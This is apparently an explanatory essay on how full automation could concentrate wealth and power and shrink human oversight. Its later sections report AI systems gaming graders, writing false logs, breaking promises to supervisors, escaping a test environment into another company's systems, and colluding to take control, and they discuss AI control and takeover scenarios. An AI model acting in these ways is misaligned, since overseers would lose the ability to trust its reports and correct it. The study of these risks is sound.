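Every process in the electricity example breaks even, so all $800 that consumers spend goes to whoever owns the electricity. The theorem identifies the same best use of the electricity whether one person owns it or everyone does.

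Trammell and Patel argue that ownership would become far more unequal under full automation. In their account, when rich people accumulate more capital, each extra machine is worth less without extra workers to use it, while workers become more valuable. They think this has limited inequality until now. They compare capital owners to the owners of oases in a desert, who can charge a lot for water. If the oasis owners all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, their combined income falls and everyone else gets cheap water.

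Machines that need no workers remove this brake, because they stay useful as their number grows. Owners' share of income, which has historically been 20% to 40% in rich countries, would rise towards 100%. Incomes would then be roughly as unequal as wealth. Economists measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth.

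Ownership of company shares is even more unequal. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. That poorer group has about half its wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel think ordinary houses would gain little value from automation, because a house in Kansas City doesn't help anyone make chips or robots.

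The gap would then keep growing if richer people saved more or earned better returns. Suppose one family's fortune grows by 20% a year and another's by 15%. After 30 years, the ratio of the first fortune to the second will be 3.6 times what it was at the start. Wages could not close the gap, since almost nobody would earn much from work.

Returns may be unequal, partly because small savers can't invest in most private companies. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Ordinary investors could buy Anthropic shares when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, but by then it was valued at about $1.4 trillion and most of its early growth had already happened.

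Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, importing machines for underused workers to operate. Owning oil or minerals would help some of them, but natural resources earn only a small part of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries. Workers everywhere would also matter less as savers. Edhan and Hellman find that investors who plan ahead would start to rely less on workers' savings even while those savings were still useful to them.

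Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. It could rise from 30% to 70% and stop. For it to reach 100%, either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must stay profitable enough to keep growing faster than labour forever. Albrecht doubts that capital will stay that profitable, partly because fast progress makes equipment obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, while older rules of thumb put the loss for capital in general at 5% to 10%. If savers want a net return of 5%, such chips must earn 35% a year before their owners will buy more.

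This objection is strong for a long transition in which people still do some essential work. It is weaker for full automation as modelled by Restrepo and by Trammell and Korinek, because the labour share then falls to zero. Even if the objection holds, a lot of inequality would remain, because with a capital share of 70% most income would still go to owners, and a small minority own most of the capital.

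Albrecht's case matters more for policy. Trammell and Patel recommend a global tax on capital that rises steeply with wealth. As long as machines still need workers, such a tax leads owners to build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines earn less. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth under full automation too, but consider it almost the only way to limit inequality.

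They also expect the tax to become harder to enforce. If one of two countries raises its rate, investors can put all new money into the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at 100%. Robot factories without workers could be built almost anywhere, and the country that attracted them might soon be rich enough to ignore everyone else's sanctions. A government that waited until the tax no longer hurt workers might no longer be able to collect it.

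Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, doubts that inequality among people would be the main problem. If everyone lived extremely well, he would not mind somebody else owning a galaxy, and a very small tax on such a large economy could support people who owned nothing. He worries instead about the unstated assumption that people would remain the owners. If the law let AI systems hold property, the best investors among them would end up with nearly all of it, and if it didn't, AI systems would struggle to do business. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also finds it odd to imagine that AI with fantastic abilities would still obey the property laws of 2025.

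### Who could give the orders?

A company's owners don't always control it, and Anthropic is an extreme example. Fortune described its voting structure in October 2026, when the company filed to go public. A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a joint company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. It lapses only after the number of founders in the joint company has been below three for 90 days.

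This arrangement could let Anthropic turn down profitable but dangerous work that ordinary shareholders might demand. It also means that spreading ownership would not be enough to spread power, because people could own almost all of the company through their pensions and still have almost no say in what its AI does.

Governments can overrule the founders. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept all legal military uses of their models. Anthropic would allow many of these uses, but not fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #156 Part 1* that the Pentagon threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract and label the company a supply-chain risk, as it might a hostile foreign supplier.

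On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported in October that one analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order says it does not require licenses. In *AI #175*, Mowshowitz called the episode a fiasco and complained that officials could now order a model's removal on 90 minutes' notice because of a misunderstanding.

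Customers lost access to these models for less than three weeks and could use others in the meantime. If banks, hospitals and food suppliers all ran on one company's agents, the same order could stop much of the economy. An official with the power to give that order could demand almost anything, and so could the company's managers if they were able to switch the agents off themselves.

A government could also gain control of AI companies without full state ownership. Noah Smith has discussed "soft nationalisation", in which a government increasingly regulates AI companies and forms close partnerships with them without taking them over, according to Patria.cz's *Bude to s AI a trhem práce podobné, jako s předchozími technologiemi?*. Smith thinks Sam Altman might accept this on good terms, while the investor Marc Andreessen would probably oppose it because it could entrench the largest companies.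 By July, OpenAI was talking about giving away 5% of the company. Close partnerships could make AI companies more accountable to voters, but they could also give one government's leaders control of the most capable systems.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the extreme case, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI systems could do that work without refusing. The report identifies three main dangers: AI systems openly loyal to a head of state or company, AI systems built with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else has. Secret loyalties could be especially hard to deal with because, before anyone noticed, they could spread to every army or ministry that used the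 model.

No such coup has happened, and today's armies still depend on people. The argument would apply only after governments had replaced many of those people. Chan and colleagues add that if AI progress accelerated rapidly, a modest military lead could become decisive, and rivals who feared this might attack first. They think checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre the rest.

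Some scholars trace democracy to workers' economic importance. Industrial workers could organise and stop production, so rulers had to share power with them. Trammell and Patel reply that the ability to do great damage can also give people power, even if nobody needs their work. A critic commenting on their essay points out that engineered diseases, their example of such damage, would harm people far more than a state that ran mostly on machines. A state that feared its citizens for this reason would also have a motive to control them more tightly.

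Chan and colleagues think the spread of AI to many actors could help keep power from concentrating in one group. If rival companies, other countries and the public soon get similar systems, no group keeps its advantage for long. But wide access also helps small groups that want to attack a power grid or spread a disease. A government could give courts, opposition parties and auditors early access to the best models without releasing them to everyone, though it would then have to choose which of its critics to trust.

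## Why would people stop overseeing much of the activity?

Human oversight could shrink without anyone deciding to give it up. Agents can produce more work than people can read, act before people can respond, and do things that few people understand. Companies that wait for human approval work more slowly than competitors that don't, and people gradually lose the skill to judge work they no longer do. Software companies already show several of these effects, although their work has not always become visibly worse with less human review.

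### More decisions than people can read

Suppose a company's AI agents make a million decisions a day, such as refunds, orders and price changes, and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 4,200 people working eight-hour days. Checking a random 1% sample would take only 42 people, but if ten of the million decisions are seriously wrong, the sample has only a 9.6% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

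To raise that chance to 90%, the company would have to check about a fifth of all decisions, which would take about 860 people. The 1% sample works better against a persistent fault. If ten decisions go wrong every day, the 42 reviewers have an even chance of seeing at least one within a week and a 95% chance within a month. By the end of the month, the agents have made 300 bad decisions, and the reviewers have probably seen about three. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every bad decision they see.

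The share of decisions that people review shrinks as the agents make more of them. If the number of decisions doubles every year and the company keeps 42 reviewers, those reviewers would read one decision in 1,600 after four years.

Something similar happened at a software company whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. Proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

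By these figures, the number of changes that nobody looked at rose about ninefold, even though people reviewed more than twice as many as before.

### Markets that move before people can respond

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is the best-documented case of automated systems acting faster than the people in charge of them. According to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, the fund company Waddell & Reed sold $4.1 billion of futures contracts that day. Its algorithm completed the sale in 20 minutes, while a sale of that size would usually take about five hours.

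According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If the market traded 100,000 contracts in one minute, the target for the next would be 9,000. If panic then doubled the volume, the target would rise to 18,000. A person would probably have slowed the selling as the price collapsed.

At its lowest point that day, the Dow Jones share index was down nearly 990 points, or 9.1%. At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that the algorithm kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose.

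Five seconds is hardly long enough to read an alert. The human decisions that mattered came earlier, when somebody chose an algorithm with no price limit and the exchange installed an automatic pause. The pause helped even though the software couldn't determine why prices were falling. This is encouraging for markets where stopping does little harm, but a hospital or a power grid can't always stop safely while people find out what is wrong.

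### Work that people no longer follow

Christiano expects AI systems to become the only real experts in many fields. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that the volume of work could overwhelm people long before any of it is too difficult for experts. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he "barely" looks at raw code anymore and that researchers increasingly depend on models even to see what is going on. Another OpenAI researcher wrote that staff have to ask a second copy of the model to read the first one's output. He thought people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

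Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the user or Claude had made each one. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

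This division of labour is sensible, but it can hide serious faults. A user who asks for a login page may approve of everything on the screen without knowing that the agent has stored the passwords insecurely.

Users who knew their subject well delegated more work at a time. A typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. At 240 words a minute, an expert would need about 13 minutes to read the output from one instruction.

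The classifier may have mislabeled some decisions. The study also left out sessions that ran without a person, so users probably make a smaller share of decisions across all use of the product than it reports.

### Approval as a habit, and the cost of waiting

Asking for permission protects people only if they think before they answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when they stop paying close attention. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and most of those requests are probably safe. But testers in an Anthropic experiment blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

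Many users had already found ways to avoid the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them altogether, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands in advance. Nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

Waiting for human approval also costs money. Among business customers, users of the automated checker completed about 25% more code changes than other users. They may have been more productive to begin with, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. But if part of the difference comes from fewer interruptions, a company that requires human approval will gradually fall behind competitors that don't. Christian Catalini, an MIT economist, told MIT Sloan that because of this kind of pressure, society probably couldn't limit AI to assisting human workers.

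Companies are most tempted to skip checks when other people pay for the mistakes. At $30 an hour, checking all million decisions in the earlier example costs $1 million a day. If each of the ten bad decisions would do $150,000 of damage and review catches them all, it prevents $1.5 million of damage a day, so society gains from it. But if the company has to pay for only a fifth of the damage, review saves it just $300,000 a day, and letting the mistakes happen is cheaper.

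### Losing the skill to judge

Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who worked with AI saved no significant amount of time on average, and they were worse at understanding the concepts and at reading and debugging code, which are skills reviewers need. But the experiments tested people learning something new, so they don't show how quickly an experienced reviewer's skills would fade.

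*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, describes a longer-term version of this problem, the "missing junior loop". Beginners become experts partly by doing routine work. If agents take over that work, fewer people learn enough to check the agents. In the simplest version of the model, expertise changes each year by

practice − d × expertise

where d is the fraction that people lose each year through forgetting, retirement or outdated knowledge. Suppose d is 5% and practice falls by 80%. Expertise will eventually fall by 80% too, but after ten years it will still be at 69% of its original level. A profession could therefore seem to have plenty of capable reviewers for years after it stopped training new ones.

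Experts may also speed up their own replacement. When a lawyer corrects an agent's contract, the correction can become training data for the next agent. A lawyer gains little by refusing to provide corrections if another lawyer will sell them.

### When checking costs more than producing

Catalini and his co-authors combine these pressures in one model. A company gives a task to an agent if the agent costs less than a person would. It checks the result only if the check fits its budget. The two costs are

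cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here, i is how hard the task is to automate, and K combines compute with accumulated knowledge. In the second formula, w is an expert's wage, t is how long a mistake takes to show, and S is the stock of human expertise.

As K grows, every task becomes cheaper to automate, but checking does not become cheaper because K does not appear in the second formula. Checking can even become more expensive if expertise declines. Suppose a check costs $40 and the company will pay up to $50. If expertise halves, the check costs $80 and the company drops it, even though the agent is no worse than before.

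The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If agents can do 90% of tasks cheaply and people can afford to check 40%, the gap is 50 percentage points. When nobody checks an agent's work, the results a company measures can diverge from the results it wanted. For example, a tutoring system can raise its satisfaction scores by giving students the answers.

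If this happens on a large enough scale, the result is what the paper calls a *hollow economy*, in which measured output soars while people get less real benefit from it and lose control. The model counts the unchecked work that goes against people's intentions as a drain on resources:

drain = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share checked) × agents' work

Alignment runs from 0 to 1. With 1,000 units of work, alignment of 0.9 and 60% of the work checked, the drain is 40 units. If alignment falls to 0.7 and the checked share to 20%, the drain rises to 240.

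This model's assumptions deserve some suspicion because they almost guarantee a growing gap. The model assumes that more compute makes production cheaper but doesn't do the same for checking. The paper does allow better monitoring tools to shorten t, but it treats them as a separate investment that society has to choose. It also counts any check that a machine can do reliably, such as a software test, as production, so whatever it still calls verification is hard to automate by definition.

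Multiplying an expert's wage by t is also questionable. It makes sense if the expert has to answer for the result the whole time, but an engineer who approves a bridge can inspect others while waiting to see whether it stands. The model treats wages and checking budgets as fixed. If unchecked work started causing expensive failures, many companies would spend more on checking, and more people would train to do it.

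Correct work can be valuable even if nobody checks it, contrary to the harshest assumption, which is that unchecked work produces nothing of value. A customer who receives the right refund has the money whether or not anyone checked the refund. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly as human review decreased. That figure would not reflect flaws that nobody had found yet, but the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that all the unreviewed work was worthless.

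The model's charts use illustrative numbers, and the paper argues that investment in checking could prevent a hollow economy. The model is therefore more useful for explaining how oversight could shrink than for predicting that a hollow economy will occur.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

As people understand less about an agent's decisions, developers train it more on results. Christiano compares this to selecting an organism for how well it does. A developer lets the agent act, scores the measured results and adjusts the model to make high-scoring actions more likely. For a purchasing agent, the score might combine prices and late deliveries, because no manager has time to follow thousands of conversations with suppliers.

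An agent trained this way can also raise its score by interfering with the measurement. Christiano's examples include code that exploits the tests people run on it and false logs that hide errors. If developers penalise the tricks they notice, the agent may learn to stop, or it may learn to use only tricks that people won't catch. Christiano said it was unclear which it would learn. People who rely on the results therefore need someone or something to check that the results are genuine.

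Other AI systems are the obvious candidates to take over the checking, because they can read logs as fast as agents write them. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers blocked only six of the dangerous commands that the automated checker missed, so adding their judgement would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. It is reasonable to let an AI system do this kind of checking.

But those commands were plainly dangerous, and quality is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety used an AI judge on GPT-5.5's freelance projects, and the judge passed nearly three times as many as human judges did. An AI checker may also share the blind spots of the agent it checks. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong. If the checker independently misses 10% of those errors, one decision in 1,000 is an undetected error. If shared training makes it miss 80% of them, eight in 1,000 are.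 *Some Simple Economics of AGI* assumes that shared errors are a very large problem, but it does not measure them.

### Don't companies already delegate and audit?

A chief executive doesn't read the company's code or check every invoice, and shareholders see even less. They rely on managers, spot checks and auditors, and most companies work well enough. On this view, a company that delegates to AI agents is doing what large companies have always done.

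The comparison holds well for common faults. Bodkin and colleagues, who want auditors to question AI researchers about their own projects, calculate that if 10% of projects have a problem, 22 audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one. If 5% do, the same chance requires 45 audits. These numbers barely depend on the total number of projects, so a small team could detect widespread sloppiness even among very many agents.

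Reviewers can also choose to check the decisions that seem most likely to be bad. If a filter could place five of the ten bad decisions among the 10,000 they check, reviewers would see those five on the first day. But people would then depend on the filter, which would probably be another AI system.

Audits are much worse at catching rare faults that do great damage, as in the ten-in-a-million example. Companies staffed by people also get a lot of oversight that nobody pays for separately. A clerk who processes refunds may notice a strange instruction, ask a colleague about it or refuse to carry it out. If agents replace 4,200 clerks, the company loses those checks, and eventually it can no longer recruit auditors who learned the work by doing it.

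Some industries already require people to show that they understand what they are responsible for. Bodkin and colleagues mention nuclear plant operators and drug manufacturers, but point out that those people work with systems whose principles are well understood. The US bank regulators' 2026 guidance on checking banks' models excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly, so a bank can use the guidance to check a credit-scoring formula but not an AI agent that approves loans.

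## Would an unsupervised economy still serve people?

An unsupervised economy could still serve people, because its companies would need paying customers and would still have human owners. But it could go wrong in at least four ways. AI systems could pursue what people measure instead of what they want, companies could start trading mainly with one another, governments could stop depending on their citizens, or many AI systems could fail at once. A deliberate takeover would require AI systems that seek power, but some of the slower failures could happen even if every system did roughly what its owner asked.

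### Why it might work

If an AI-run bakery sells stale bread, its customers can go to another bakery. They don't need to supervise either one or know how it works, just as few people supervise their baker today. As long as people have money and a choice of sellers, companies have to offer them something they want.

AI systems could also expose one another's cheating. A rival's agent could test the bakery's bread every morning and publish the results. In the second-hand markets that Wang and colleagues simulated, cheating brought almost no extra profit once they assumed that buyers inspected the goods.

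Owners who couldn't understand a company's work could still dismiss its management. They would see whether their dividends arrived, and they could pay to have another developer's AI system examine the accounts.

All this works best for things people can notice. Customers will notice stale bread the same day, but not an ingredient that damages their kidneys over 20 years.

Competition can also weaken without anyone planning it. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published an experiment in which simple pricing programs competed in a simulated market. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they learned to keep prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

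Real shops can't experiment for that long, but evidence from German petrol stations, which Hadfield and Koh mention, suggests that the effect also occurs outside simulations. In places with two stations, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted pricing software. The software did what the stations' owners wanted, at their customers' expense.

### Getting what people measure

Suppose a police force asks an AI system to reduce reported crime. The system could prevent crimes or make them harder to report. If it tries thousands of methods and keeps whatever lowers the figure, it will probably end up doing both.

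Christiano built a general argument from cases like this in *What failure looks like* (2019):

1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, and AI will make it far more powerful.
2. Much of what people want, such as a good life or a true understanding of the world, is hard to measure.
3. People can correct bad measures for a while, but eventually the systems become too complicated for them to do so.
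4. Society will therefore move towards goals that are easy to measure, and people will lose their influence over its direction.

Christiano expects companies in this world to profit increasingly by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, and their advisers would persuade them that their money was changing the world when it wasn't. People really would get richer for a time, so they might never agree that anything had gone wrong. The hollow economy that Catalini and his co-authors describe is similar.

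In a 2021 story, Christiano imagined people trying hard to keep an AI-run economy serving them. An AI financial adviser puts a client's savings into a fraud, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened. People respond sensibly by penalising any system whose results later turn out to be false, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors. This works for years, but it also trains the AI systems to make sure that nobody reports trouble. In the end, the systems seize the cameras and the records, and people can no longer find out what is happening. Warnings are no longer useful by then, because the AI auditors trained to be suspicious always report a problem and the others never do.

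These stories could come true without AI systems that set out to gain power, but they do require systems that pursue the score instead of what it was meant to measure. There is now some evidence that training can produce such systems.

This is hard to test for because a model that pursues a high score behaves just like one that aims to help, as long as the score rewards helping. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found a way to tell the two apart by changing what models believed about the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's work during training (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

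Højmark and colleagues took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and taught the other the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

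| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it was more honest than the early version. Training against a good grader can therefore produce good behaviour, but that helps little in an economy where nobody can tell whether the grader is good.

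OpenAI had given these versions no safety training, so they are not the o3 that customers used. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others. But newer models show related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues note that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

The best reason to doubt Christiano's conclusion is probably that people already live with bad measures. Schools teach to the test and companies make their quarterly results look better than they are, but sooner or later somebody notices and changes the rules. People would also have AI systems to help them design better measures. Christiano himself expected a better outcome than the ending of his 2021 story, mainly because he thought people would have a long time to work on the problem.

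That is a good answer when the damage eventually becomes visible, as when a fraudulent fund runs out of money, but a weaker one when all the evidence comes from sensors and auditors that AI systems also run.

### Companies that need only one another

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a different failure in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, software first advises managers and then replaces them. Companies that keep slow human decision-makers fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing come to trade mostly with one another, and eventually they can operate together without any other companies. Critch calls this group the *production web*.

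At first, people benefit from plenty of cheap goods, so they can't show a court that the companies have harmed them. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Later, the companies no longer need to keep people happy, and they use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

Critch's two main premises are that competition rewards companies that produce more and faster, and that people slow production down. He concludes that if nothing restrains the competition, companies will first remove people from the decisions and then stop providing for them.

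Critch wrote several versions of the story, and the ending hardly changes between them. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate as well. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the group, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. If he is right, fixing one company or one AI system would achieve little, because others would take over its role.

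Companies often trade with one another. A steel mill sells nothing to households, but its steel ends up in their cars. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts US consumer spending at about 70% of GDP, so most chains of production still end with people. No group of companies comes close to the independence that Critch imagines. The competitive pressure is easier to find, for example at the software company where people reviewed a smaller share of the code after its technology chief asked staff to double their output.

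The main difficulty with the story is explaining how owners would lose control of their companies. AI systems that faithfully served a company's shareholders would have no reason to cover the Earth with factories that made nothing for those shareholders.

People might give up control of the economy a little at a time. A board that meets its AI chief executive every week might switch to once a year because its rivals have, even if every board would prefer that they all keep meeting weekly. Small departures from what the board wanted could then accumulate. If each of 100 successive delegations preserved 99% of the board's intentions, and the losses never cancelled out, only about 37% would be left.

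Competition alone seems too weak to force companies to let people starve. If one company reinvests all its profits and grows by 20% a year, while a rival pays 5% of its profits to its owners and grows by 19%, the first will be about 1.5 times as large as the second after 50 years. If the rival paid out half its profits, it would grow by 10%, and the first would end up more than 75 times as large. In a very rich economy, a small share of profits could support a lot of people, so owners could be generous without falling far behind. This assumes that the larger company, or the country behind it, can't take the smaller one's property.

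The production web therefore depends on companies serving their owners less and less well, which is a form of misalignment even if nobody could point to a single faulty system. It doesn't depend on AI systems wanting power.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Governments that rely on taxpayers and soldiers have a reason to educate them and to keep them reasonably content. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, step by step, because these no longer depend on human participation. Kulveit and colleagues argue for it roughly as follows:

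1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing works without human labour and thought.
2. AI will replace much of that labour and thought.
3. Votes and purchases alone will be too weak to keep these institutions serving people, especially as companies can use their wealth to influence politics and culture.
4. People could therefore lose their influence for good, even if no AI system ever tried to take power.

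The closest existing example is the *rentier state*, a country whose government is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. Such governments depend less on their citizens' taxes, and they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. It might also not need human soldiers or police, who today can refuse orders. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, so much depends on the institutions a country already has when the money arrives.

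Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, an idea could spread widely even while badly harming the people who read it.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that a remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can then afford food and rent, but they rely for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

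People might remain comfortable while their share of the economy and their say in it shrank. In a more extreme version, AI companies would outbid them for land and energy, and even necessities would become hard to afford. There is little sign of either so far. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that labour has received around 60% of US income for more than a century, so the economy still depends heavily on human work.

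The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which accepts that people would stop earning wages but points out that they would still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, developers can make so many copies that their wages fall to little more than the cost of running each copy, and governments can tax what is left. People with money would also decide which films, books and ideas found an audience.

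According to the critique, those who would lose power include the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies. Truthful AI advisers would warn them that they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. On this view, everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

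According to the critique, a gradual process also gives people time to respond, and handing decisions to AI is not bad in itself. People are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned systems might give them more effective control over their problems.

This is a convincing argument that not everyone would lose power. It is much less reassuring for people who own little and run nothing, because even if it is right, governments could lose their reason to serve ordinary citizens. For those people, the outcome could resemble a seizure of power by a small group, even if nobody planned it. Most people could therefore gradually lose power without AI being misaligned, although misalignment would probably be necessary for everyone to lose it.

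The critique also describes a version its author finds more plausible. In it, about 20 AI companies compete for users, and many users prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People who insist on the truth can still buy a truthful assistant, but they become a shrinking minority with a shrinking share of the wealth.

### Many systems failing together

The optimistic case relies on AI systems to catch one another's faults, which works only if they don't all have the same fault. *Scaling sameness*, by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, describes how ten similar agents might check a bridge design and all approve it because they share a blind spot. To the engineer in charge, their agreement looks like strong confirmation. This can happen even if nobody intends harm and each agent is trying its best to do what people want.

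In his 2023 talk, Christiano considered a worse possibility, in which the shared fault is a willingness to take control from people. A single AI system that tried this would fail, because other systems would stop it or alert someone. So each system with this fault would behave well, and people would see nothing wrong. But if the systems could succeed by acting together, they would all have the opportunity at the same time.

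Christiano compared this to a revolt. Hardly anyone joins a revolt that looks certain to fail, but many people may join once they expect others to. A war or another shock that weakened human control could set off the same change among the AI systems. *What failure looks like* adds that the change could be quiet. For example, military leaders might give an order one day and find that nothing happens.

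This version does require many misaligned systems whose makers haven't noticed the misalignment. In 2023 Christiano called these outcomes fairly plausible, with a probability in the tens of percent, and said that if the problem was real, experiments would probably give clear evidence of it in advance.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, compare the incident to the course a takeover attempt would follow, but note two important differences: the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely.

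The incident is therefore evidence that many agents can go wrong together, but not that they would turn against people in general. Højmark and colleagues' results don't show that either, because a model that acts to get a good score from its grader may have no other goal.

The natural defence is to use a variety of AI systems. Systems from different developers, with different training, are less likely to share a fault, and a revolt is risky to join if any participant might report it. Small failures would also warn people, but the warning helps only if developers find the cause. Christiano and Wiblin say that penalties for cheating sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly. A developer who trained away each visible fault without finding its cause could end up with systems that looked safer than they were.

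### How likely is a takeover?

Christiano has become much more worried this year. In November he told a Toronto audience that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He saw a material risk even within 6 to 18 months. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and that trying to stop them would be as hopeless as one person trying to stop the US army.

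An OpenAI board member would put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes they won't, so he expects a lower but still exceptionally high risk. In September he had estimated the chance at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The 50% figure assumes the fastest possible development, so it doesn't replace the 15%, which was a forecast of what would really happen.

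Christiano says each of these numbers is a subjective opinion, with no mathematical model behind it. Part of the change since September comes from his view of AI research, where he raised the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds by November. His figures cover only a takeover, so they exclude a slow decline in which people stayed rich but lost their influence.

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks many people who worry about an AI takeover are wrong to focus on whether there will be an intelligence explosion. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), he argues that if an explosion is possible, it will happen. Halving the pace of AI progress might delay it from 2032 to 2037, and he doesn't believe governments could stop progress completely. Alignment research would fall behind as soon as the explosion began.

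Smith also argues that ordinary progress, of the kind already visible in mathematics, is fast enough to transform the world. At this rate, AI will surpass people in most fields fairly soon, even without an intelligence explosion. Steady progress in AI could still change the economy in bursts. Electrification and computer-controlled machines raised productivity this way because each use spread quickly once it became worthwhile.

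His point about ordinary progress is the stronger of the two. Bad measures, self-sufficient companies and governments that no longer need taxpayers could all arise without an explosion. But he is too quick to dismiss a delay of a few years. *What failure looks like* treats its two dangers, the pursuit of easily measured goals and AI systems that seek influence, as worse when progress is fast. With five extra years, developers could test several generations of models for the kind of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found, before the economy came to depend on AI.

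## What could keep people in control?

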